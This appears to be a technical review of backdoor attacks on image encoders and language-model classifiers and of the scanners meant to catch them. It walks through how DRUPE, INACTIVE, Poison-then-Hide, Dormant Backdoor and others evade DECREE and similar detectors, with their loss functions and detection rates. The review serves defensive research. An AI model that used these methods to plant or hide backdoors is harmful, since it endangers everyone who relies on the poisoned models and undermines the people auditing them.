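DECREE scans image encoders for backdoors by searching for a small patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same vector. An attacker can evade it by keeping the patch but spreading out the vectors it produces, or by replacing the patch with a faint change to the whole image. Some attacks try to do both, which makes it hard to tell why the scanner missed them. Defenders need to know why, because searching for more kinds of trigger won't help if the vectors no longer cluster, and loosening the test for clustering won't help if the search can't reproduce the trigger.

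### How DRUPE spreads out the vectors

DRUPE, which Tao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), still uses a patch as its trigger. Five of the six researchers had helped develop the DECREE scanner, so the team knew it well when they designed the attack. As in BadEncoder, the attacker chooses the later task and the wrong label in advance. DRUPE uses three photographs of the target class as reference images.

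Tao and colleagues first measured what makes BadEncoder detectable. On one encoder, the representations of triggered images formed the usual tight cluster and were 14 times as far from those of clean images as two random sets of clean images were from each other. A few entries in the triggered vectors were unusually large, so the simplest fix was to make these vectors as short as clean ones, but that only cut the distance roughly in half.

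DRUPE instead reduces the distance directly. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points along many random directions. For each direction, the attacker projects both sets of vectors onto a line, sorts them, and compares the values at the same rank. In slightly simplified notation, the distance is

$$d \;=\; \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\int_0^1 \big|C_s(z)-B_s(z)\big|^2\,dz\right)^{1/2}$$

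where S is the number of directions, and C_s(z) and B_s(z) are the values at rank z, from 0 to 1, among the clean and the triggered images.

The attacker divides d by σ, the spread of the clean vectors, because the encoder could otherwise make d small by moving all its vectors closer together. The triggered images' vectors would then still lie outside the cloud of clean vectors, and the encoder would become less useful.

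This moves the triggered images into the clean cloud, but they could still sit there in one tight cluster. To spread them out, the attacker crops and recolours each reference photograph to make about 50 variants, which together give a rough picture of where the target class lies. The full loss is

$$L \;=\; \beta\,\frac{d}{\sigma} \;+\; \big(L_{ref} + \alpha L_{poi} - L_{approx}\big) \;-\; L_{asr} \;-\; L_{func}$$

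All five L terms on the right are average cosine similarities. Training raises those with a minus sign and lowers the other two:

- **L_approx** compares each reference variant's vector with the one a clean encoder gives it.
- **L_ref** compares variants of different reference photographs.
- **L_poi** compares triggered images with one another.
- **L_asr** compares each triggered image with its nearest reference variant.
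- **L_func** compares the vectors of clean images before and after the attack.

The weights α and β change during training according to a rule borrowed from the scanner Neural Cleanse.

In the DECREE paper's adaptive test, the goal of pushing the representations of triggered images apart conflicted with the goal of pulling them all towards that of one photograph. DRUPE reduces this conflict by letting the representations spread over a region.

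### What DECREE and Beatrix detected

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and with two older attacks on classifiers, AdvEmbed and the WB attack, which they adapted to encoders. They ran DECREE on ten encoders per attack. They also tested Beatrix, which checks individual images for unusual vectors, on 1,000 triggered images per attack. These results are for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with classifiers for traffic signs used to measure attack success:

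| Attack | Attack success rate | Similarity among triggered images | Distance from clean images (d/σ) | Encoders DECREE flagged | Triggered images Beatrix flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.3% | 0.99 | 12.95 | 10 of 10 | 987 of 1,000 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 0.98 | 2.67 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1,000 |
| WB attack | 98.6% | 0.97 | 1.98 | 10 of 10 | 121 of 1,000 |
| DRUPE | 97.2% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 1,000 |

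DECREE raised no false alarms on ten clean encoders. Beatrix flagged about 50 of every 1,000 clean images, so its 80 detections for DRUPE are little better than its false alarm rate.

AdvEmbed and the WB attack show that Beatrix and DECREE respond to different properties. Both attacks move the representations of triggered images close enough to those of clean images that Beatrix misses most of the triggered images. However, the triggered representations still form a tight cluster, and DECREE flags every encoder. An attack that evades Beatrix may therefore still fully collapse the representations of triggered images.

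Tao and colleagues also trained DRUPE without the terms that spread out the vectors. Similarity among the triggered images rose from 0.34 to 0.99, and DECREE could detect the backdoor again. The attack success rate was about 97% with or without those terms. The patch was the same in both versions, so the spread of the vectors explains why DECREE missed the backdoor in the full version. Evading detection reduced performance only slightly. Across nine combinations of pretraining data and later task, DRUPE's average success rate was 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and accuracy on clean images was 0.8 percentage points lower.

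This result undermines the conclusion from DECREE's own adaptive test that evasion is very difficult without a large loss of attack success. The penalty in that test was a poor way to spread out the vectors, and a better-designed attack avoided most of the loss.

DECREE missed all ten encoders, but with such a small sample, its true detection rate could still be as high as about 26%. Tao and colleagues also used DECREE's standard threshold and don't report the size of the patches it recovered from DRUPE encoders. A higher threshold might catch some of these encoders if their patches were only slightly too large, but it wouldn't help if the patches were as large as those from clean encoders.

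### Why ordinary-looking vectors still produce the wrong label

Triggered images can blend in with clean ones and still almost all receive the same wrong label, because the distance d averages over random directions, while a classifier needs only a few particular ones. Suppose the trigger shifts every vector by the same amount along one of 512 dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to that shift, so the shift adds only about 1/√512 of its length, or less than a twentieth, to d. A shift large enough to decide the label can therefore have little effect on d.

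The attacker's knowledge of the task makes this possible. In the toy model of random noise, an attacker who doesn't know the task would have a hit rate of only about 69% on a two-label classifier at a similarity of 0.34. DRUPE's attacker has photographs of the target class and can use them to shift the vectors in a useful direction. The comparison is rough, because clean images already have a similarity of 0.23 in this encoder and the real classifier has 43 labels.

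The attack also depends on good reference photographs. When Tao and colleagues deliberately chose three atypical ones, the success rate fell to 68%. Using ten photographs instead of two helped the attacker, raising the success rate from 96.0% to 99.0% and lowering the similarity among triggered images from 0.49 to 0.35.

Spreading out the vectors makes the backdoor less able to survive fine-tuning, at least in the toy model. On a ten-class object task, DRUPE succeeded 96.7% of the time when the user trained only the classifier, but 48.6% of the time when the user trained the whole model. Tao and colleagues consider full training less likely with large encoders. When CLIP classified images by comparing them with captions, DRUPE succeeded 91.4% of the time, and DECREE again failed to detect it. DECREE also failed to detect DRUPE in a Vision Transformer, where the attack succeeded 84% of the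 time.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the method could work for text encoders, using paraphrases instead of cropped photographs, but they didn't test this. A text version could be a problem for LMSanitator and Patronus, because both require the trigger to move sentence vectors far from their usual positions and cluster them tightly.

### What a defender who knows about DRUPE can do

DRUPE's triggered images may still cluster around each of the three reference photographs. To test whether a defender could exploit this, Tao and colleagues gave DECREE sets of images in which a known share would land near the same reference once triggered. They filled the rest of each set with random images.

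| Share of images near the same reference | DRUPE encoders flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 60% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Collapse therefore still occurs within each group, and DECREE can find it if given images from the same group. But only the attacker knows which images belong together. Tao and colleagues tried sorting clean images into three clusters by their vectors and scanning each cluster, but this classified only 60% of 20 encoders correctly. The clusters looked no more distinct in backdoored encoders than in clean ones.

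They also calculate how likely a defender is to pick a suitable set at random. With k reference photographs and a set of m images, the chance that all of them belong to one group is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m-1}$$

For three references and 15 images, which they consider a typical minimum for a useful search, this is about one in five million.

This estimate is too favourable to the attacker, because in their own experiment it was enough for 80% of the images to belong to the same group. The chance that at least 12 of 15 random images belong to the same group is about one in 1,200. At 20 seconds per scan, a defender who kept drawing new sets would need about six and a half hours on average to find a suitable one. The calculation assumes that the groups are equal in size and that the 80% result also holds for sets of only 15 images. Running more than a thousand scans would also make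 a false alarm more likely, so the defender would need a stricter threshold.

Letting the search find the groups itself might be more efficient. It would look for a small patch that moves every image close to one of several points. Tao and colleagues didn't try this, but they did replace cosine similarity with ordinary distance, which left accuracy at 50%, no better than guessing. They also built DECREE-Wass, which also requires triggered images to lie far from clean ones. It detected nine of ten encoders whose attacker had only shortened the triggered vectors, but none of the DRUPE encoders, which is unsurprising because DRUPE's loss removes that distance.

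### Replacing the patch with a faint change

Tao and colleagues used a patch partly because the subtler triggers that DECREE's developers tried had hardly worked on encoders. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* explains why those triggers failed and how an attacker can fix the problem.

A faint trigger often resembles the alterations used in pretraining, such as shifted colours, which the encoder has learned to ignore. The paper proves that if an encoder gives identical vectors to every copy of an image made with a certain set of alterations, a trigger from the same set can't produce a distinct vector. An attacker who changes the weights could break this property, so the theorem helps to explain why such triggers are hard to plant but doesn't show that they are impossible.

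INACTIVE, the attack in that paper, trains a small network to add a different faint change to each image. This generator has three aims:

- The triggered image should differ in hue, saturation and brightness from the altered copies used in pretraining.
- Its vector should be close to that of a reference image from the target class.
- It should still look like the original image.

The attacker trains the generator and the encoder in turn. On six combinations of pretraining data and task, INACTIVE succeeded between 98.0% and 99.8% of the time, while WaNet, an earlier faint trigger, averaged 11% when planted with BadEncoder. In one test, leaving out the colour term cut INACTIVE's success rate from 99.6% to 67.8%. INACTIVE also fooled human inspectors 49.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the patch used in BadEncoder and DRUPE.

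DECREE missed INACTIVE's encoders, which scored between 0.15 and 0.39, above its threshold of 0.1. The INACTIVE paper gives two reasons: the trigger isn't a visible patch, and the attack narrows the gap between triggered and clean images.

Only the first reason has good support. The paper also tracks how the distributions of vectors change during training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Between epochs 10 and 100, the divergence between clean and triggered images rose from 12.8 to 19.0, while the divergence between triggered and reference images fell from 0.50 to 0.002. This means the triggered images moved away from the clean images and towards the reference images. The encoder's own loss doesn't spread them out either, because the term that narrows the gap applies only to the generator.

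INACTIVE escaped Beatrix, which flagged none of 500 triggered images on one encoder and five of 500 on another. But AdvEmbed also escaped Beatrix, with a similarity of 0.98 among its triggered images, so INACTIVE's vectors may look ordinary individually and still cluster tightly. INACTIVE most likely escaped DECREE because no single small patch can imitate a faint change that covers the whole image and varies from one image to the next.

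### Three later attacks

One research group has since published three more attacks. In two of them, IPBA and HPE, the attacker takes part in federated learning instead of releasing a finished encoder. Several participants train a shared encoder on their own private images, and a central server repeatedly averages their weights. In the standard tests, the attacker controls one of five participants.

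*IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts INACTIVE's approach to this setting. Its generator also makes faint changes to the whole image, and it uses the sliced Wasserstein distance to keep triggered images close to clean ones. In *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker again supplies the encoder. DSBA also generates a separate trigger for each image, but it penalizes the encoder itself for the distance between triggered and clean images. *HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) again uses a small visible patch and brings the triggered images closer together.

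| Attack | Trigger | Intended change to the representation | Attack success rate | DECREE score (flagged below 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INACTIVE | Faint change to the whole image, different for each image | Triggered images move to the reference image; a generator term limits their distance from clean images | 98.0–99.8% | 0.15–0.39 |
| IPBA | Faint change to the whole image, different for each image | Triggered images move to the target class; a generator term limits their distance from clean images | 92.8–99.9% | 0.19–0.37 |
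| DSBA | Faint change, different for each image | Triggered images move to the target but match the mean and variance of clean images | Claimed to be higher than for earlier attacks | Claimed to be robust to mainstream defences |
| HPE | Small visible patch | Triggered images move closer together | Over 91% | Claimed to escape; result shown only as a chart |

IPBA's results don't show which of its two changes defeats DECREE. A two-dimensional plot shows its triggered images mixed in with clean ones, but they could still form a tight cluster in the full space, and Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the triggered images' vectors are to each other. As with INACTIVE, the encoder's loss has no term that spreads the vectors out. When Wang and colleagues removed the generator's distance term, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time, but they didn't report a DECREE score for that version.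 The trigger's form is again the more likely reason that IPBA evades DECREE.

DSBA's design could remove both of the properties DECREE relies on. Its encoder loss compares the overall distribution of triggered vectors with that of clean ones:

$$L_{dist} \;=\; \lambda_{js}\, D_{JS}(P_{c}\,\|\,P_{p}) \;+\; \lambda_{stat}\Big(\|\mu_{c}-\mu_{p}\|^2 + \|\sigma_{c}-\sigma_{p}\|^2\Big)$$

Here P_c and P_p are the distributions of clean and triggered vectors, D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, and μ and σ are their means and variances. A tight cluster has almost no variance, so matching the variance of clean images should spread the triggered ones out. But another term pulls every triggered image towards one vector that represents the target class. The two terms conflict, as in DECREE's own adaptive test, so the amount of spread depends on their weights. DRUPE seems to handle this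 conflict better by using the nearest of many reference variants.

HPE's evasion of DECREE is the hardest to explain. HPE's loss treats images with the same trigger as matching pairs and pulls their vectors together. DECREE searches for a small patch that causes such a tight cluster, yet Wang and colleagues report that it misses HPE. The federated setting may be the reason. They ran DECREE on the server, which excludes flagged uploads from the average. The attacker keeps each upload close to the shared encoder and changes mainly weights that other participants rarely update. A single upload might therefore contain only a weak backdoor that builds up over many rounds. If so, HPE's evasion is weak evidence that DECREE would miss the finished encoder.

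GhostEncoder, which the DSBA paper describes briefly, uses steganography to hide its trigger in ordinary images. DECREE would probably miss it as well, because a small fixed patch poorly imitates that kind of change. This is an inference from the form of the trigger, not a measured result.

It is also hard to tell from the published scores how far DECREE would need to change. The tests of INACTIVE and IPBA used the standard threshold of 0.1 and did not include scores for clean encoders. Scores of 0.15 or 0.19 might still stand out if clean encoders of the same type scored much higher. However, at least one clean encoder has scored in that range, so a higher threshold could cause false alarms. For faint triggers, it would make more sense to limit how much each pixel may change than to limit the patch's size. A search with that limit might find a fixed pattern, but could still miss a trigger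 that differs from image to image.

### Looking for spread-out backdoors in a finished classifier

DRUPE's shift is easier to find once there is a classifier, because the classifier shows which directions matter. Even so, Neural Cleanse missed one DRUPE classifier, giving it an anomaly score of 1.84, just below its threshold of 2.

A newer method, class subspace orthogonalisation, makes such scanners more sensitive. Some classes get a high score only because their ordinary features are easy to recognise. The method suppresses those features while the scanner calculates each class's score, so what remains is more likely to come from a backdoor. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, adding the method to MMBD, an existing classifier scanner, raised the detection rate for DRUPE from 4% to 60%.

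The test ran each scanner five times on each of five backdoored traffic sign classifiers. If the percentages count individual scans, they correspond to 1 and 15 detections in 25 scans, and repeated scans of the same classifier aren't independent evidence. The improvement is large, but the better scanner still missed 40%. The classifiers also included the attacker's target class, which someone scanning a downloaded encoder can't assume.

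Other defences check the inputs instead. DeDe, from Hou, Li and Yao (2024), uses a decoder, a network that turns an encoder's vector back into an image. If a trigger makes the encoder give a photograph of a dog the vector of a truck, the decoded image should look unlike the dog. This comparison doesn't require triggered images to have similar vectors, so spreading those vectors out shouldn't defeat it by itself. BackdoorIDS, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense also work from inputs or clean representations instead of searching for a trigger.

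Unlike an encoder scanner, a detector that checks inputs has an actual triggered image to examine and doesn't have to reconstruct one. But it can raise an alarm only after the attacker has used the trigger, and the user has to keep it running for as long as the encoder is in use.

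## Attack experiments with backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning

An attacker can also release an encoder in which the trigger does nothing yet. The backdoor activates when the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, so a scanner that inspects the encoder at download has to detect the backdoor while it is still dormant.

A backdoor can stay dormant until fine-tuning because further training often hides what a network has learned without erasing it. If an attacker plants a backdoor and then trains the network to ignore the trigger, later training on something else can undo that second step. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) compare this to the way language models partly lose the effects of safety training when users fine-tune them on ordinary data.

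### Earlier attacks of this type

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced the Latent Backdoor. Suppose a released model recognises celebrities, and the attacker wants to pass as a particular employee of a company that will fine-tune the model. The attacker trains the model so that the trigger produces the employee's features in an inner layer, then removes the employee from the list of labels. With no matching label, the backdoor stays dormant until the company adds its staff to the list. The attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time on four tasks, but only if the user froze the layers that held the backdoor. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that its success rate drops from 99% to zero when the user trains every layer.

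Hibernated Backdoor, from 2022, trains the model so that clean and triggered images change the weights in similar ways. Later training on clean images therefore also strengthens the backdoor.

Shin and Park's attack, DeferBad, plants an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier, then hides it by training only some of the layers to ignore the trigger. In one ten-class test, the attack's success rate was 97% after planting, 0.07% after hiding and 94% after the user's fine-tuning. With 200 classes, the success rate after fine-tuning reached only 33% for the same network and trigger, and stayed at 0.04% for a different network.

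*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAB, an attack on language models that needs no trigger in the input. The attacker repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning run and adjusts the starting weights so that the run produces the unwanted behaviour. One model advertised a product in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the rate was only 0.6%.

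### The three stages of Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues wanted a backdoor for image encoders that would activate even when the user fine-tunes every layer on a different kind of image. Their attacker collects a small surrogate dataset that resembles the user's data but shares no images with it.

**Choosing a trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean model on the surrogate data to imitate what users might do. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern δ, covering the whole image, that works on these copies but not on the original:

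$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \lambda_{base}\,L_{base}(f_\theta,\delta) + \lambda_{ft}\,L_{ft}(\{f_{\theta'_k}\},\delta)$$

Here f_θ is the original model and the f_θ'k are the fine-tuned copies. L_base grows when the original model gives triggered images the attacker's label, and L_ft grows when the copies fail to do so. Each colour value can change by at most ε, which is 8 out of 255.

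**Poisoning alongside the real task.** The attacker now trains the original model on clean and triggered surrogate images together:

$$L_{poison} = \lambda_{clean}L_{clean} + \lambda_{pois}L_{pois} + \lambda_{KD}L_{KD} + \lambda_{SP}L_{SP}$$

L_clean trains the model on the user's likely task, and L_pois trains in the backdoor. The last two terms keep the model's outputs and weights close to the original's, so that it still works as a general encoder.

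**Suppressing the backdoor.** Before release, the attacker replaces L_pois with a penalty on the trigger's effect:

$$L_{sup} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max\big(0,\; m + z_{adv} - \max_{k\neq adv} z_k\big)\Big]$$

where z_adv is the score of the attacker's label on a triggered image and the z_k are the scores of the other labels. The penalty reaches zero once another label leads by the margin m.

Jin and colleagues think learning the real task is essential because it ties the backdoor to features that fine-tuning preserves. A model can learn the backdoor long before it learns the task, so they saved versions with similar backdoor strength but different accuracy. The more accurate versions had more effective backdoors after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). The researchers also prove that the trigger will work if the user's fine-tuning stays close enough to a simulated run, but acknowledge that this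 doesn't explain why clean training reactivates the backdoor.

### Success before and after fine-tuning

The experiments used six datasets and four architectures (CLIP, DINOv2 and two sizes of ResNet). In the main comparison, the user's tasks were reading house numbers, classifying aerial photographs into 45 scene types, and detecting tumours in tissue samples. The attacker's label was "parking lot" for the aerial photographs and "no tumor" for the tissue samples. The last column gives the best result among the earlier attacks that aim at a chosen label.

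| Encoder and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best earlier attack, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP, aerial scenes | 6% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, tumours | 58% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CLIP, tumours | 13% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

Poison-then-Hide beats earlier attacks by a large margin on aerial scenes but nearly ties with them in two of the five rows. The success rates include images that already belong to the attacker's class, so guessing would give a success rate of about 50% in the tumour task, which has two labels.

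The comparison may also be unfair to FAB. Jin and colleagues had to adapt it from an attack on language models that uses no trigger to an attack on image encoders that uses one. On CLIP with aerial scenes, their version succeeded almost 100% of the time before fine-tuning and 2% afterwards, although FAB was designed to stay dormant until fine-tuning.

The low rates before fine-tuning are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. In every row, the released model's accuracy on the user's task was about the same as guessing or worse, so its labels reveal little about how the encoder represents a triggered image. An encoder scanner examines the vectors, and Jin and colleagues don't report how similar the triggered images' vectors were at release. The suppression penalty also acts on label scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the vectors look normal.

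### The attacker has to anticipate the task

A Poison-then-Hide attacker must guess the family of tasks and choose a class that the user's task will include, so the attack isn't task-agnostic in the way that POR or NeuBA is. To attack a system that detects pneumonia, for example, the attacker would need some chest X-rays of pneumonia.

The attacker's guess doesn't have to match the user's data exactly. In one test, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned it on another. By a stricter measure that counts only images the trigger switches to the attacker's label, the attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 18% for FAB. The attack's success rate was 49% for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2.

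The attack failed when the two datasets differed more. Jin and colleagues prepared encoders with photographs of house numbers, then fine-tuned them on handwritten digits. Both datasets had the same ten labels, and the fine-tuned classifiers were 99% accurate, but the trigger switched the classification of only 0.04% of the images, compared with 45% on house numbers.

The backdoor can also disappear if the user's data contain the images that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. When all of these images were present, the attack's success rate was zero. When a quarter were present, it averaged 47% but varied greatly between runs. An attacker who builds the surrogate dataset from popular public images therefore runs some risk of losing the backdoor.

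### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 encoders for aerial scenes.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small patch that produces each label | Flagged none of 5 released models and 1 of 5 fine-tuned ones, for the wrong label |
| DECREE | Searches for a small patch that makes images' vectors alike | Flagged none of 5 released and none of 5 fine-tuned models |
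| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are rarely active | Cut success on fine-tuned models to 20% and accuracy to 62%; more fine-tuning restored accuracy, but success rose to 48% |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to imitate a clean reference | Cut success below 4%, but it rose to between 7% and 47% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects inputs that a decoder reconstructs badly | Rejected 79% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP |
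| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to resist them | Left success at almost 100%, and at 82% after more fine-tuning |
| CLIP-Inspector | Searches for a faint whole-image change that produces each label | Flagged all 5 CLIP models; repair cut success to 2% and kept accuracy at 95% |

The form of the trigger explains DECREE's failure better than the backdoor's dormancy does, because DECREE also missed the fine-tuned models, in which the trigger worked 87% of the time. The same explanation fits INACTIVE and IPBA, whose triggers are also faint changes to the whole image. The backdoor would probably have escaped DECREE even without the hiding stage.

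The test also included only five backdoored models. DECREE missed all five, but its true detection rate could still be as high as about 45%. Jin and colleagues used their own version of DECREE, which raised no false alarms on ten clean models, but they don't report trying it on a backdoor that DECREE was known to catch.

### How CLIP-Inspector found the backdoor

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) designed *CLIP-Inspector* for a different threat, in which a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its task by prompt-tuning. The provider hides a backdoor in the small added network and leaves the encoders clean.

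The scanner needs a list of possible target labels and about 1,000 unlabelled images that don't belong to any of them. For each label c, it searches for one faint pattern that gives all the images this label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here D is the set of images, ℓ_c is the score for label c, and ε again limits the change to each pixel. A backdoored label should be unusually easy to reach, with a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector merges the success rate and loss into a combined score for each label and flags the model if the highest combined score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

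It classified 47 of 50 prompt-tuned models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. It also detected three backdoors planted in CLIP's image encoder. A scan of 50 labels took less than an hour on one high-end graphics card.

Jin and colleagues' five-out-of-five result warrants some caution because they don't report running the scanner on clean CLIP models. If clean labels' scores were normally distributed, the highest of 45 would cross the threshold about 64% of the time, causing a false alarm. Jindal and colleagues saw far fewer false alarms, but they used different models.

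The repair, which trains the model on correctly labeled images that carry the reconstructed pattern, is stronger evidence that the scanner found the real backdoor. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, it cut average attack success from 84% to 6%, but only to 47% when the pattern was reconstructed for the wrong label. The fall to 2% on Poison-then-Hide therefore suggests that the reconstructed pattern closely imitated the attacker's trigger.

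Jindal and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of ten models. They conclude that any change that reduces detection would inevitably harm the attacker, but one adaptive attack is not enough evidence for that.

As published, CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP. Its search uses only the score for each label, so a version for other image classifiers seems possible. Jin and colleagues didn't try one on their ResNet-50 models.

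### Fine-tuning itself as the trigger

At AAAI 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues presented *Dormant Backdoor*, an attack that they say requires no knowledge of the user's task. They call fine-tuning the trigger, although the attacker must still add a faint pattern to each image after fine-tuning. They reason that fine-tuning changes a model in similar ways even when users' data differ.

The attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, which turns the poisoned weights θ_p into θ'_p. The attacker then adjusts the starting weights and the pattern δ together to minimise

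$$L(M(x+\delta;\theta'_p),\,y_t) + \lambda_u L(M(x;\theta'_p),\,y) + \lambda_s D_{KL}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta_p)\big)$$

The first term makes the trigger produce the label y_t after the simulated fine-tuning. The second preserves accuracy, and the third keeps the released model's predictions close to those of a clean model with weights θ_c.

The third term seems to stop the trigger from working at release, because the success rate before fine-tuning rose from 0.3% to 99% when Li and colleagues removed the term. It isn't obvious why it would have this effect, since it compares predictions only on clean images.

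The attack was tested on CLIP, which was then fine-tuned on five datasets with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. With other fine-tuning methods, it succeeded between 94% and 99% of the time, including 96.5% when the user trained all the weights.

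These rates are much higher than Poison-then-Hide's on CLIP, but the user had only 16 training images per class, which may have changed the model less. The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task is also hard to assess, because the target was the first class of each user's dataset and Li and colleagues don't explain how an attacker with only ImageNet would target that class.

Dormant Backdoor passed seven defences, including Neural Cleanse, but none was an encoder scanner. Li and colleagues give the results only as pass or fail and don't report any scans after fine-tuning. In their plot of the fine-tuned model's outputs, the triggered images form one tight cluster. A scanner that looks for clustering might therefore find the backdoor after fine-tuning, if its search could produce a faint pattern.

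Prompt-tuning also activated the backdoor, with a 94% success rate. This method leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so the released encoder probably already responded to the trigger in a way the classifier didn't yet use. If so, the backdoor was dormant only in the predicted labels, and scanning the vectors might have found it before any fine-tuning.

### What a defender can do

The most direct response is to scan again after fine-tuning, when the backdoor is active and the user has labels to guide the search. DECREE and Neural Cleanse did almost no better on Poison-then-Hide in the second scan. CLIP-Inspector succeeded, and the models it scanned were probably fine-tuned, since they were 95% accurate on the user's task. A second scan therefore helps only if the scanner can reproduce the trigger. Each finished model also needs its own scan, so a model hub can't do it once for everyone.

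A hub could instead fine-tune a copy of each encoder on a few common tasks and scan the results. None of these attack papers tests this defense. The fine-tuning tasks would need to include one similar to the attacker's intended task, since fine-tuning on handwritten digits didn't activate a backdoor prepared for house numbers. But Poison-then-Hide's backdoor activated when the attacker and the user had different aerial photographs, so a public dataset of similar images might be enough. An attack that activates on almost any data, as Li and colleagues claim theirs does, should be easier to expose this way.

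The nearest published evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which uses fine-tuning to probe language models for hidden behaviour. In one example, with the trigger "Harry Potter", the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how anomalous they looked. The group with the trigger entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, before the backdoor worked reliably. So a half-formed backdoor can leave a trace, but a deliberately suppressed one may behave differently. The method also requires the defender's prompts to include the trigger.

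Disturbing the model directly takes less compute. One existing detector randomly shuffles a network's internal channels and measures how the predictions change. Shin and Park found that it scored a model with a dormant DeferBad backdoor at 3.43, compared with 1.49 for a clean model and 6.62 for one with an ordinary backdoor. CLIBE, which searches for a backdoor by changing a text classifier's weights, might also work on dormant backdoors, since fine-tuning activates them by changing the weights.

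## Independent retests and scans of published models

Almost all the results so far come from developers testing their own scanners or attacks, who have a stake in the outcome. Independent tests are rarer, and the most thorough one covered finished classifiers, not encoders. Scanning published models provides another check, because nobody prepared those models to suit a particular scanner.

### Training a backdoor harder or more gently

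Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether scanners still work when the attacker changes only how intensely the model trains on poisoned data. They used existing trigger types and added no loss term to evade the scanner.

Yan and colleagues tested three scanners. PICCOLO and DBS both search for trigger words. The third, a meta-classifier, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It computes five statistics of the weights in each layer, such as the average and the maximum, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) uses them to judge whether the model has a backdoor. They built 100 example models, half of them poisoned, to train and tune the meta-classifier.

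Most of the suspect models were RoBERTa-base classifiers for one of two tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, or whether a forum post contains hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or a sentence structure. Each backdoor had one of three training intensities:

| Setting | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples poisoned | 3% | 0.5% | 3% |
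| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| When training stops | At 70% attack success | At 70% attack success | After 200 passes through the data |

Scanner benchmarks usually use moderate training. In conservative training, the attacker tries to change the model no more than the backdoor requires. In aggressive training, the attacker tries to make the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar ones.

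These are the detection rates, averaged over the three triggers:

| Task | Scanner | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Forum posts | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Forum posts | Meta-classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta-classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

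Conservative training lowered detection in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and scanner. Aggressive training also lowered it in 12, but not the same 12. An attacker who could pick the better of the two for each combination would have lowered detection in 15. In the other three, the scanner already caught at most 5% of the backdoors.

The attacker sacrificed little attack success or clean accuracy. Conservatively trained backdoors still succeeded 74% to 91% of the time, and aggressively trained ones succeeded every time in five of the six combinations of task and trigger. Accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

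To choose a training intensity that evades detection, the attacker would need to know which scanner the defender uses. When the trigger was a rare word in a film review, PICCOLO detected 5% of the moderately trained backdoors but 93% of the aggressively trained ones. DBS detected at least 90% of the rare-word backdoors in the forum task at every training intensity. Yan and colleagues think a single rare word is easy to reconstruct.

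The samples also seem small. The individual rates for moderate and conservative training are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 models each, so a fall from 45% to 35% may mean only two more misses. The larger falls are too big to explain this way.

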